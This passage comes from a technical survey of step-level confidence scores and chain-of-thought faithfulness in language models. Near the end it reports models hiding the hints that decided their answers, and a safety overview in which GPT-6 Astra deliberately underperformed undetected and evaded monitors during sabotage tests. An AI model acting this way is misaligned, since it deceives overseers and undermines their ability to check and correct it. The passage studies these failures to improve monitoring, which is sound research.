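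The trained model placed its first markers throughout the reasoning, not just at the end. On six factual datasets, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but most or all of this gain may come from better formatting. The untrained model ended with the required answer line only 58.9% of the time, while the trained model almost always did. If responses without that line counted as wrong, the untrained model was right in about 30% of the responses that had it.

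Guo and colleagues also used the markers to decide when to look up more information, with a small classifier on the model's activations making the final choice. On development questions, this method triggered a lookup for 88.2% of wrong answers, compared with 15.1% before training, and 83.2% of its lookups were for wrong answers. About 71% of answers on the six datasets were wrong. If errors were as common on the development questions, the method's precision was only about 12 points higher than that of looking up every question.

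These tests show that a marker can signal a wrong answer early enough to act on, but not that it identifies the faulty step, because the labels again covered only the answer.

### Rewarding each step against its own label

Labels for separate steps would remove the ambiguity. Lee and Lee cite *MM-Boundary*, a 2025 method by He and colleagues that calibrates confidence at each reasoning step in multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. The most direct reward would give each step its own Brier penalty. With $v_i$ as 1 for a right step and 0 for a wrong one,

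$$R = y - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - v_i)^2.$$

Suppose the first of two steps is right and the second is wrong. Confidences of 0.9 and 0.4 have an average squared-error penalty of 0.085, compared with 0.26 for 0.6 and 0.6, and 0.585 for 0.4 and 0.9. The model minimizes its expected penalty by reporting, for each step, the probability that the grader will mark it as right. Whether it learns conditional or standalone confidences therefore depends on how the grader marks steps that rely on earlier errors.

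This reward would also encourage the model to pad its explanations. An inference with a 60% chance of being right has an expected penalty of at least 0.24, but adding three restated premises at 100% lowers the minimum average to 0.06. Using the sum instead of the average would remove the benefit of padding but favour merging steps. Two inferences with independent 90% chances of being right have a total expected penalty of at least 0.18, while the minimum for a single step containing both is 0.154.

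One way to avoid both incentives is to train the confidences on existing solutions. Someone divides each solution into steps and labels each step, and the model learns only the confidences, much as CalibSFT trains confidence on wrong responses without training their reasoning. A first attempt could use the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected in 2023. However, those solutions come from another model, and a model that learns to judge them may not judge its own equally well.

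## Step scores that do not rely on the model's word

Training can improve the confidence scores a model states, but they are still self-reported. A step's score can also come from other explanations of the same question, the probabilities of the step's tokens, or the model's activations as it writes. Such a score can check the stated confidence or replace it. Most of these methods are used to choose a better answer, so published results seldom show whether a low score identifies the faulty step.

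### Agreement among explanations

Tanneru and colleagues wanted an alternative to the near-constant percentages their prompts had produced, so they had the model explain its answer again under slightly different conditions and measured how closely the new explanations agreed with the original. In one version, InstructGPT paraphrased the question ten times and the model answered each paraphrase. In the other, the model answered the same question five times at a temperature of 1, a setting that makes its wording vary.

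To compare two chains, *a* and *b*, they used an entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Let $E(a_i, b_j)$ be 1 if the classifier finds that step *i* of one chain and step *j* of the other entail each other, and 0 if not. With $N_a$ and $N_b$ steps in the two chains, the agreement score is

$$\mathrm{CoTA}(a,b)=\frac{1}{N_a+N_b}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{N_a}\max_j E(a_i,b_j)+\sum_{j=1}^{N_b}\max_i E(a_i,b_j)\Bigr).$$

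This is the share of steps across both chains that have a match in the other chain. Suppose the three-step peaches explanation is compared with a two-step one whose steps are "Steven has 11 more peaches than Jake" and "Steven has 17 + 11 = 28 peaches". If these match steps 1 and 3 of the original, each chain has two matched steps and the score is (2 + 2)/5 = 0.8. The explanation's final score is its average agreement with the ten or five alternatives. Tanneru and colleagues call this average "uncertainty", although it rises with agreement and they treat high values as confidence.

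They report only this average, but the same comparisons could give a score for each step. If $b^{(1)}, \dots, b^{(N)}$ are the alternative explanations, the share of them that contain a match for step *i* is

$$r_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\max_j E\bigl(a_i,b^{(k)}_j\bigr).$$

Ishii and colleagues' sampled confidences for separate facts work in this way, and they were much better calibrated than the stated ones.

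The average for the whole explanation can obscure a serious disagreement. Suppose another three-step explanation copies both premises and then subtracts, concluding that Steven has 6 peaches. CoTA is still (2 + 2)/6 ≈ 0.67 because the copied premises match, even though the two explanations differ on the only inference and on the answer. The score for step 3 alone would show the conflict. Neither score can detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

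Tanneru and colleagues report that explanations of right answers agree with their alternatives more than explanations of wrong answers do, but the significance tests in their appendix give weaker support. Of the ten comparisons for each model (five datasets, each with two ways of varying the explanation), none reached significance at the 5% level for GPT-3.5, and four did for InstructGPT, all on math word problems. On StrategyQA, wrong answers had slightly higher agreement in all four comparisons. Each test used about 100 questions, so it could easily miss a modest effect. If half the answers were wrong and the scores followed a normal distribution, a difference would become significant only at an AUROC of about 0.61.

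The method needs only the model's text. With ten paraphrases and five steps per chain, it requires ten extra explanations and 250 comparisons between steps. The entailment model can be small, since five different ones gave nearly the same scores on the math problems.

### Comparison with correct solutions

A step that recurs in many samples may be correct, or it may be a common mistake. To tell these apart, Liu, Chen and colleagues compare each step only with solutions that reached the right answer (*Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, 2026). They sample 20 solutions to each question at a temperature of 1 and use an answer key to find the correct ones. Their methods are named after the information bottleneck, a principle for keeping only the part of an input that helps predict a target.

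The simpler method, NIBS, needs no training. If *R* is the set of correct solutions, step $s_i$ gets the score

$$c_i=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{S\in R}\operatorname*{Agg}_{t\in S}\,\mathrm{sim}(s_i,t).$$

Here sim is the similarity of two steps, computed with an entailment model or from sentence embeddings. Agg is the maximum or the mean over the steps of one correct solution. With the maximum, the score is close to $r_i$ above, except that it uses only correct solutions.

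NIBS matches sentences one by one and ignores how they depend on each other. The other method, GIBS, has the model write its solution as a graph, with intermediate results as nodes and the operations that produce them as links. An algorithm compares this graph with the graph of each correct solution and finds the largest part they share. A step's target score is the share of correct solutions for which the common part includes that step. A small neural network learns to predict these targets from 2,000 graphs. It can then score a new solution in a single pass, with no answer key or further samples. On GSM8K this took 0.05 hours, compared with 19 hours for computing the common parts directly, and the AUROC was about the same.

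Liu and colleagues tested the methods on GSM8K, on competition mathematics (MATH) and on MoreHopQA, whose questions require facts from several passages. GPT-4o labelled each step right or wrong. The table compares the methods' AUROC over steps with that of the best of four scores based on token probabilities.

| Dataset and model | Best token-probability score | NIBS (entailment, maximum) | GIBS |
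|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.479 | 0.710 | 0.691 |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 0.520 | 0.745 | 0.729 |
| GSM8K, Phi-4-reasoning | 0.525 | 0.660 | 0.789 |
| MoreHopQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.551 | 0.494 | 0.647 |
| MoreHopQA, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 0.610 | 0.666 | 0.808 |
| MoreHopQA, Phi-4-reasoning | 0.601 | 0.580 | 0.662 |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.514 | 0.517 | 0.586 |
| MATH, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 0.519 | 0.531 | 0.581 |
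| MATH, Phi-4-reasoning | 0.528 | 0.604 | 0.695 |

GIBS did best in seven of the nine settings, but on MATH it was not far above chance for two of the three models. The comparison also favours the new methods because, unlike the token-probability scores, they learned from right answers. One token-probability score, P(True), is close to asking for a step confidence. The model judges whether the step is correct, and the score is the probability it gives to "true". The AUROC of P(True) ranged from 0.40 to 0.53.

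Human labels give a different ranking of the two methods. On the steps that Lightman and colleagues' labellers marked, NIBS reached an AUROC of 0.818 with the mean entailment score, while GIBS reached 0.656. Those solutions are ordinary text, and Liu and colleagues could only turn them into a straight line of steps, so GIBS had little structure to use. NIBS therefore looks like the better choice for a typical numbered explanation, if some correct solutions are available.

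Steps after an error are often easy to recognize as wrong, which could inflate these results. When Liu and colleagues kept only the first error in each faulty solution, the AUROC of GIBS on MoreHopQA was 0.616 for Llama, 0.789 for DeepSeek and 0.684 for Phi-4. GIBS therefore doesn't depend on the later errors. For Phi-4, however, a score based on the spread of the token probabilities did equally well without labels. In a manual check of 50 faulty solutions per model, the step with the lowest GIBS score was the human-identified error in 80% of cases for DeepSeek and 60% for Phi-4. These rates are high enough to guide a reader's attention, but not to replace a full check.

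The scores are less suitable as probabilities. The ECE of GIBS ranged from 0.18 to 0.41, which does not fit the paper's description of its scores as well calibrated. Part of the reason may lie in the training loss for a step with target *m* and score *p*:

$$L = H(p) + \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(p,m).$$

The cross-entropy CE pulls *p* towards *m*, but the entropy *H* is smallest at 0 and 1, so it pushes *p* towards those extremes. If λ is 1 and a step appears in 70% of the common parts, the loss is lowest at a score of about 0.90. Also, a step's share of the common parts is not the probability that the step is right.

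Often there is no answer key, so Liu and colleagues tried treating the most frequent answer as the right one. On MoreHopQA, the AUROC fell only from 0.808 to 0.784 for DeepSeek and hardly at all for Phi-4, but for Llama it fell from 0.647 to 0.573. Llama's most frequent answers were often wrong, with only about 28% of the solutions chosen this way correct according to the answer key.

They also used the step scores to help models correct themselves. They gave each model one more attempt at MoreHopQA questions it had answered wrongly. On some attempts the model was told only that its answer was wrong, and on others it was also shown its earlier reasoning and the low-scoring steps. The step feedback raised the success rate by up to 13.5% over answer feedback alone.

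In one case, the question asked for the palindromic number closest to the year in which the publisher of the *Bellingham Review* was founded. The publisher is a university founded in 1886, so the answer is 1881, but the model had used 1977, the year the magazine was founded. GIBS gave low scores to the steps with this error, and the model then corrected it.

The gain may not come entirely from locating the error. The prompt with step feedback also included an instruction to give a different answer from the previous one, while the prompt with answer feedback did not. A comparison with randomly chosen steps, under otherwise identical instructions, would show how much the scores contribute.

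### Probabilities of the tokens that matter

Token probabilities can give a step score from a single explanation, but it is hard to choose which tokens to count. Averaging over a whole sentence mixes uncertainty about the content with uncertainty about the wording.

Razghandi, Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *CER*, count only the result of each step, which is a number in mathematics and a name in factual questions. The step's confidence $c_j$ is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in that result. For the whole chain, later steps get more weight:

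$$C=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} j\,c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} j}.$$

In the earlier five-step example, with a confidence of 0.60 at step 4, this gives 0.858. If the 0.60 were at step 1 and the other values kept their order, it would give 0.927. A doubtful first step therefore lowers the score least, even though all the later steps may depend on it. The product of the five confidences is 0.482 in both cases.

CER uses *C* to weight votes. The model writes ten chains at a temperature of 1, then CER adds the scores of all chains with the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Razghandi and colleagues tested this on four small open models and five datasets, with 500 questions from each dataset. CER was more accurate than the best of seven other methods in 18 of the 20 pairs of model and dataset, and equal to it in the other two. The largest gains were 7.4 percentage points in mathematics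 and 5.8 on factual questions. With a small reasoning model, the gain over plain majority voting was only 0.4 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on TriviaQA.

The intermediate results contributed to these gains. When Razghandi and colleagues used only the confidence in the last answer, accuracy was lower on all five datasets for both models they tried. The aggregation rule mattered little, since the product and the minimum performed about as well as the weighted average.

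None of this shows that a low $c_j$ identifies a wrong step, and $c_j$ should stay high when the model sets up the wrong calculation and then computes it correctly. Once a model has misread the peaches problem and written "17 − 11 =", the next token is almost certainly 6, so the result gets a confidence near 1. Any doubt would have appeared earlier, when the model chose between "fewer" and "more" or between minus and plus, but CER does not count those tokens.

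A wider choice of tokens might catch such errors. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *CoT-UQ*, have the model pick out keywords from each of its steps and rate their importance to the answer from 1 to 10. If keyword *w* has importance $t_w$ and probability $p(w)$, the score is

$$C=\frac{\sum_w t_w\,p(w)}{\sum_w t_w}.$$

The keywords and their weights depend on what the model reports about itself, but the probabilities don't. After the explanation, the method needs two more requests but no repeated sampling. Like CER, it requires token probabilities, which some providers withhold.

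Zhang and Zhang report that adding information about the reasoning to existing methods raises AUROC by an average of 5.9 percentage points. They also test Self-Probing, in which a model rates its own answer, which allows a direct comparison with a stated confidence. The table shows AUROC averaged over two sets of factual questions and three sets of math problems.

| Confidence in the answer | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-13B |
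|---|---|---|
| Self-Probing | 0.525 | 0.546 |
| Self-Probing, with steps or keywords from the reasoning | 0.551 | 0.580 |
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 0.567 | 0.549 |
| Weighted keywords, lowest token probability in each | 0.646 | 0.626 |

The keywords are clearly better than the models' own ratings at separating right answers from wrong ones, though 0.65 is still a weak signal. The smaller gain for Self-Probing is probably somewhat overstated, because Zhang and Zhang chose whether to show the model steps or keywords after comparing the results on some of the same datasets. Averaging the keyword probabilities within each step would give a step score, but the labels cover only final answers, so these tests don't show whether that score would find errors.

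### The weakest stretch of a long trace

In a trace of thousands of tokens, an average can hide a short breakdown. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, therefore score a trace by its weakest stretches or by its end. They start from the probabilities of the *k* most likely tokens at each position *i*:

$$C_i=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j).$$

The value is high when one token dominates. With *k* = 2, it is 0.69 if the two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 each and 2.31 if they have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Because it can exceed 1, it is not a probability, and calibration error cannot be computed for it directly.

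The *group confidence* is the average of $C_i$ over a sliding window, typically of 2,048 tokens. The score of a trace is its lowest group confidence, the mean of the lowest tenth of its group confidences, or its *tail confidence*, which is the average of $C_i$ over the last 2,048 tokens. For stated confidences, the lowest group confidence resembles the minimum rule, and the tail confidence resembles the last-step rule.

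Fu and colleagues sampled 512 traces per problem, kept the 10% with the highest scores, and took a vote among their answers, weighting each by its trace's score. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on four mathematics competitions.

| Competition | Majority vote of all traces | Top tenth by tail confidence | Top tenth by weakest stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 96.7% | 97.4% | 96.5% |
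| AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| BRUMO 2025 | 86.7% | 89.4% | 82.9% |
| HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 88.9% | 90.5% |

The 99.9% is the paper's headline result, but AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the gain over majority voting is less than one problem on average. On HMMT, the same filter lowered the model's score by about one problem. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to high-confidence traces that are wrong, and suggest keeping the top 90% as a safer option. Smaller models sometimes gained more. For DeepSeek-8B, tail filtering raised accuracy on HMMT from 69.6% to 83.9%.

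The lowest group confidence can also be used to save computation. The model first completes 16 traces to set a threshold, then abandons any new trace as soon as its group confidence falls below that threshold. Sampling ends early if the votes largely agree. On AIME 2025, the strict version was 97.9% accurate and used 84.7% fewer tokens than majority voting, though it still generated about 49 million tokens for the 30 problems. The 99.9% accuracy came from a different setting that needed all 512 complete traces.

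A window of 2,048 tokens is too coarse for finding a faulty step. It would cover more than half of an average Qwen3-32B trace on MATH-500 and the whole of most numbered explanations. Fu and colleagues also observe that confidence drops around words such as "wait" and "think again". Kim and colleagues found that those words often accompany sound reasoning, so the model may be checking its work where confidence is low.

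### Reading the activations

All the token-based scores depend on what the model is about to write, and a model can assign high probability to a false step. Chen, Hu and Hong (2026), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, instead look for information about truth in the model's activations. Each of their training examples contains a question, the steps so far, and a next step that is either true or false. For the question of whether coral is an animal, a true next step is that the polyps catch plankton with their tentacles, and a false one is that they carry out photosynthesis.

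A simple classifier was trained for each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, using the head's activations at the last token of the step. The best classifiers distinguished true steps from false ones with up to 85% accuracy. This figure is probably a little too high for new steps, because it is the best result from many heads tested on the same validation data. Most of the useful heads were in the middle layers, so a method that reads only the final layer would miss much of the signal.

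Chen and colleagues then trained a single predictor on the combined activations of the best heads, using as many heads as one layer contains. The predictor gives each new step a confidence between 0 and 1. Because the examples include the earlier steps, this score is close to the confidence that a step is right if the earlier steps are right.

The predictor guides the reasoning while the model writes. In *beam search*, the model proposes several next steps, keeps the most promising partial chains and continues from those. The score of a proposed step is

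$$\text{score}=(1-\lambda)\,P+\lambda\,c,$$

where *P* is the probability with which the model generates the step, *c* is the predictor's confidence and λ sets their balance. Suppose one step has *P* = 0.7 and *c* = 0.5, and another has *P* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.8. With λ = 0.5 they score 0.60 and 0.65, so the search prefers the step that the model was less likely to write.

Chen and colleagues report higher accuracy on mathematical, symbolic and commonsense problems than with majority voting or a search guided by a process reward model. But they tested the predictor's calibration on final answers, not on steps. Its confidence in a step may therefore help rank alternatives even if it is not accurate as a percentage.

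The predictor takes little compute to run because it is a single linear layer. Labelling steps for training and generating extra candidates at each step of the search take more resources. The predictor also requires access to the model's activations, so outsiders can use it only with open models. The regression scorer in *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* also requires labelled examples, but it uses only the text.

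### Access, cost and results

Only two of these methods, agreement and comparison with correct solutions, work with a closed model that returns only text, because the others need token probabilities or activations. The results in the last column measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | What it scores | Access needed | Main cost | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
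| Agreement, Tanneru and colleagues | Whole explanation | Text | 5 or 10 more explanations | Right answers had significantly higher agreement in 4 of 20 tests |
| NIBS, Liu and colleagues | Each step | Text and an answer key | 20 solutions per question | AUROC of 0.818 on human step labels |
| GIBS, Liu and colleagues | Each step | Text as a graph; answer key for training | Training on 2,000 graphs, then one pass of a small network | AUROC of 0.808 on GPT-4o's step labels |
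| CER, Razghandi and colleagues | Result of each step, then the answer | Token probabilities | 10 chains per question | Accuracy 7.4 points above the best alternative |
| CoT-UQ, Zhang and Zhang | Answer, from keywords in the steps | Token probabilities | 2 more requests | Average AUROC gain of 5.9 points |
| Deep Think with Confidence, Fu and colleagues | Long stretches of a trace | Probabilities of the likeliest tokens | Up to 512 traces per question | 99.9% on AIME 2025, against 97.0% for majority voting |
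| Hidden-state predictor, Chen and colleagues | Each proposed step | Activations | Labelled steps and several candidates per step | Best attention heads up to 85% accurate on steps |

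## Whether a confident explanation is a faithful one

All the scores so far measure whether a step is right or whether other explanations also contain it. They don't show whether the step helped produce the answer. Suppose a user asks a model whether 91 is prime, and the prompt contains the line "Answer key: no". The model replies that 91 = 7 × 13 (100%), that a number with such factors is not prime (100%), and that the answer is no. Both steps are true, and the confidence in them is justified. But if the model took its answer from the key, and would have answered yes had the key been "yes", then the factorization played no part in the answer.

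*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes such a case as a shortcut from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the written chain. Justified confidence in the steps doesn't rule out a shortcut, and low confidence doesn't indicate one. In the misread peaches problem, the false premise that Steven has fewer peaches than Jake led the model to 6, so a well-calibrated model would give low confidence to the most influential step.

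### Answering before the reasoning is complete

Removing part of a chain can show whether it affects the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) do this with a test they call *early answering*. They cut each chain after every sentence, starting with no sentences, and asked the model for its most likely answer each time. Let $a_k$ be the answer after the first *k* of *n* sentences, and let $m_k = \Pr(a_k = a_n)$ be the rate at which it matches the final answer. Frequent early matches suggest that the reasoning is *post hoc*, meaning that the model wrote it after the answer was settled.

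Lanham and colleagues summarize the result as the area over the curve of match rates. This is roughly the average share of early answers that differ from the final one:

$$\mathrm{AOC} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}(1 - m_k).$$

Suppose in the peaches problem the model answers 6 with no steps, 6 after step 1 and 28 after step 2. Two of the three early answers differ from the final 28, so the area is about 0.67. If all three early answers were 28, the area would be 0.

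They tested a chat model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks.

| Task | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Area over the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 |
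| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

The model relied most on its chains in the tasks it was worst at without them. The rank correlation between accuracy without a chain and the area, which measures this reliance, is −0.92. The gain in accuracy from the chain predicts reliance less well. On LogiQA the gain was only about one point, but the area was the second largest. Lanham and colleagues also varied difficulty directly by having models add 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. Models gave the same answer with and without a chain more often on easier sums, and larger models did so more often than smaller ones.

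An explanation can be faithful even when the model's early answer matches its final one. A model may be able to answer 28 at once and still take its answer from step 3 when it writes the steps out. To check for this, Lanham and colleagues put a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there. If the final answer stays the same, the model probably ignored the step. The eight tasks ranked in almost the same order on this test as on early answering.

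A changed answer does not prove faithfulness either. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) compares only the answers given with no chain and with the full chain, and notes that a chain can pass this test while containing logical errors. It adds that asking for the answer alone may change how the model processes the question. Lanham and colleagues could not independently observe the model's real reasoning, so they treat each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure.

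### Agreement and faithfulness across five datasets

Tanneru and colleagues used early answering to examine whether confident explanations are also more faithful. They measured confidence as the agreement among repeated explanations. For InstructGPT, they compared each dataset's mean agreement with its faithfulness and reported a positive correlation for four of the five datasets. They suggest that uncertainty estimates can therefore be used to test faithfulness.

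Each dataset contributes only one point to this comparison, so no dataset has a correlation of its own. The claim presumably means that four of the five points follow a rising trend, which is weak evidence. If agreement and faithfulness were unrelated, at least four of the five points would still fall in rising order about 14% of the time (17 of the 120 possible arrangements).

The type of question could also produce the trend. Three of the datasets have numerical answers, and the questions in the other two have two possible answers. If a model guesses at random until its reasoning is complete, half of its early answers will match the final one when there are two options, but almost none will when the answer is a number. The math datasets would then look more faithful even if the model relied on its reasoning equally in all five. Dividing $1 - m_k$ by $1 - g$, where *g* is the match rate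 expected from guessing, would remove this difference.

The amount of working a question needs may matter too. Math word problems are hard to answer without working, so an early answer seldom matches the final one. Their working is also fairly standard, so repeated explanations tend to agree. A general knowledge question allows a quick guess, which a model can justify with many different facts. Both quantities would then be higher for the math datasets, even if neither affected the other.

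Within a dataset, the relation could even run the other way. On an easy question, the model may know the answer at once and write the same explanation every time. A constructed example shows how this would look:

| Questions | Mean agreement | Early answers that differ from the final one |
|---|---|---|
| Math, easier half | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Math, harder half | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Yes-or-no, easier half | 0.50 | 0.20 |
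| Yes-or-no, harder half | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Within each dataset, the explanations with more agreement are less faithful, so a reader who used agreement to choose between them would pick the less faithful one. Agreement and faithfulness appear to rise together across datasets because the math dataset has higher averages for both. A better test would compare each explanation's agreement with its own early answers and compute the correlation separately for each dataset. Tanneru and colleagues, following earlier work, measured faithfulness only for whole datasets.

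They also report a positive correlation for explanations that list the important words in a question, but here the two measures overlap. The confidence score measures how little the ranking of words changes when the question is paraphrased, and the faithfulness score measures how little it changes when the important words are replaced with synonyms. A model with stable rankings would score well on both, regardless of what it used to reach the answer.

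None of this evidence concerns the stated percentages, which varied too little to track faithfulness.

### Influences that the chain leaves out

Early answering can show that a model didn't need its chain, but not what it used instead. Researchers can test for a particular influence by introducing it themselves. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether models that followed a hint acknowledged it in their chains. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that, in this study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

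Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer. One attributed it to a Stanford professor, another claimed that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and others revealed a supposed answer key. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

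These rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Using a different classifier raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. The studies show that models often fail to mention an influence that decided their answer, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

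Models acknowledge the hint less often in the text that users see. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), which analyzes the same kind of experiment, reports that neither the trace nor the reply acknowledged the hint in 11.8% of cases. An explanation with step confidences is usually part of the visible reply, so it may omit an influence that appears in the trace.

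Step confidences might still help when a hint is wrong, because a chain that justifies a wrong answer usually contains an error. When the hint is correct, like the answer key in the example about 91, there is no error to find. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern is general, models are least likely to acknowledge a shortcut when step confidences can't help reveal it.

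A newer model can write a less revealing chain than an older one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less *monitorable* than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its misbehaviour is harder to detect from its chain. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks.

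OpenAI cautions that the findings come largely from such adversarial tests, and reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. Monitorability is also narrower than faithfulness, since a monitor needs only enough information to recognize misbehaviour. Still, a model that can control its chain of thought can leave out a reason for its answer, and the confidence stated for each step covers only the steps it includes.

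### Steps that make no difference

A chain can matter as a whole while many of its steps do not. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measure the effect of a single step by slightly changing the numbers in it. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. Let $p(c, x)$ be the probability that the model gives its original answer when asked immediately after the step. Here *c* is 1 if the earlier steps are intact and 0 if not, and *x* is the same for the step itself. The score is

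$$\mathrm{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(|p(1,1)-p(1,0)| + |p(0,1)-p(0,0)|\bigr).$$

The first difference shows whether the model needs the step when the rest of the context supports the answer. The second shows whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the rest of the context doesn't. In one example, the earlier steps contain altered numbers and a later self-check contains the correct calculation. The self-check deserves high confidence, but it doesn't influence the model's final answer, which is wrong.

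Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is at most 0.005. In tests of three recent open models on the MATH dataset, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. These shares probably overstate how many steps don't affect the answer. Because the model has to answer straight after the step, an early step that matters only through later ones can score near 0. For example, if a long solution begins by defining *x*, the model can't yet give the answer whether or not the definition is intact. Consistent with this, later steps had higher scores on average.

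Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid both the edits and the forced answer. They let the model finish its reasoning many times from just before a step and many times from just after it. The step's *advantage* is the resulting change in the probability of the original answer:

$$A_i = \Pr(\text{same answer} \mid S_1, \dots, S_i) - \Pr(\text{same answer} \mid S_1, \dots, S_{i-1}).$$

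In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error, and the two remarks look almost equally important in the text. After the first, the probability of its final answer didn't change. After the second, the model found a wrong sign in a coordinate, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

A step can have an advantage near 0 even if the answer depends on it. If the model would almost always write that step next, the probability before the step already reflects it. This could be true of the addition in the peaches problem.

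Du and colleagues also tested whether language models could identify the influential steps by reading the chain. Capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score possible given the noise in the labels. Training a model for the task helped greatly when the final answer was wrong, but much less when it was right. These results come from small Qwen3 models on mathematics, so they may not hold elsewhere. They suggest that human readers should not assume a step mattered just because it looks important.

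### Sounding as sure as the model is

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, study a different kind of faithfulness: whether a model sounds as sure of a step as it internally is. Their score for step $s_i$ is

$$F(s_i) = 1 - |D(s_i) - C(s_i)|,$$

where *D* is how decisive the wording is and *C* is the model's internal confidence, both between 0 and 1. A step worded with a decisiveness of 0.95 when the internal confidence is 0.60 scores 0.65. The decisiveness comes from Gemini-2.5-Flash, which rates the wording, so the study does not cover stated percentages.

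Nobody can read internal confidence directly, so Gani and colleagues estimate it in three ways. The recurrent estimate combines token probabilities with hidden states and carries uncertainty forward from earlier steps. The token estimate uses the measure from *Deep Think with Confidence*, divided by 8 and capped at 1. For the resampling estimate, the model continues ten times from just before the step, and the score is the share of continuations consistent with what it originally wrote. The table gives the dataset-level scores for two models on competition mathematics (AIME) and very hard expert questions (HLE).

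| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Decisiveness | Score, recurrent | Score, token | Score, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, AIME | 0.628 | 0.834 | 0.788 | 0.788 | 0.661 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, HLE | 0.063 | 0.680 | 0.760 | 0.785 | 0.651 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 0.869 | 0.753 | 0.777 | 0.766 | 0.665 |
| QwQ-32B, HLE | 0.112 | 0.545 | 0.710 | 0.742 | 0.660 |

DeepSeek-R1-8B was right about ten times as often on AIME as on HLE, but its scores on the two benchmarks were nearly the same. A model can therefore express its confidence faithfully and still be badly overconfident if its internal confidence is also too high.

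A model could score in this range, which Gani and colleagues call moderate, without matching its wording to its confidence at all. If internal confidence were spread evenly between 0 and 1, wording with a constant decisiveness of 0.5 would score 0.75. The rank correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence is more informative, because constant decisiveness can't raise it. For individual steps, this correlation averaged 0.45 with the token estimate, 0.21 with the recurrent estimate and 0.16 with the resampling estimate. So the wording carries some information about internal confidence, but how much depends on which estimate one trusts.

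Training on long reasoning traces made the match worse. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B's decisiveness on graduate-level questions fell from 0.804 to 0.463, while its recurrent confidence rose from 0.841 to 0.888. The score dropped from 0.821 to 0.529. The model had learned to write hesitations and self-corrections that did not reflect lower confidence, which fits Kim and colleagues' finding that doubt words often accompany sound reasoning. Prompts that help other models express their confidence faithfully made almost no difference to reasoning models.

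One could apply the same score to stated step confidences by replacing $D(s_i)$ with $c_i$. For a model that writes 100% beside every step, the score would equal its internal confidence. For DeepSeek-R1-8B on AIME, the score would then average 0.91 with the token estimate and 0.73 with resampling, although the stated numbers would contain no information. A perfect match would show that the model reported its confidence in a step accurately, but not that it used the step.

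### Asking for a confidence in faithfulness

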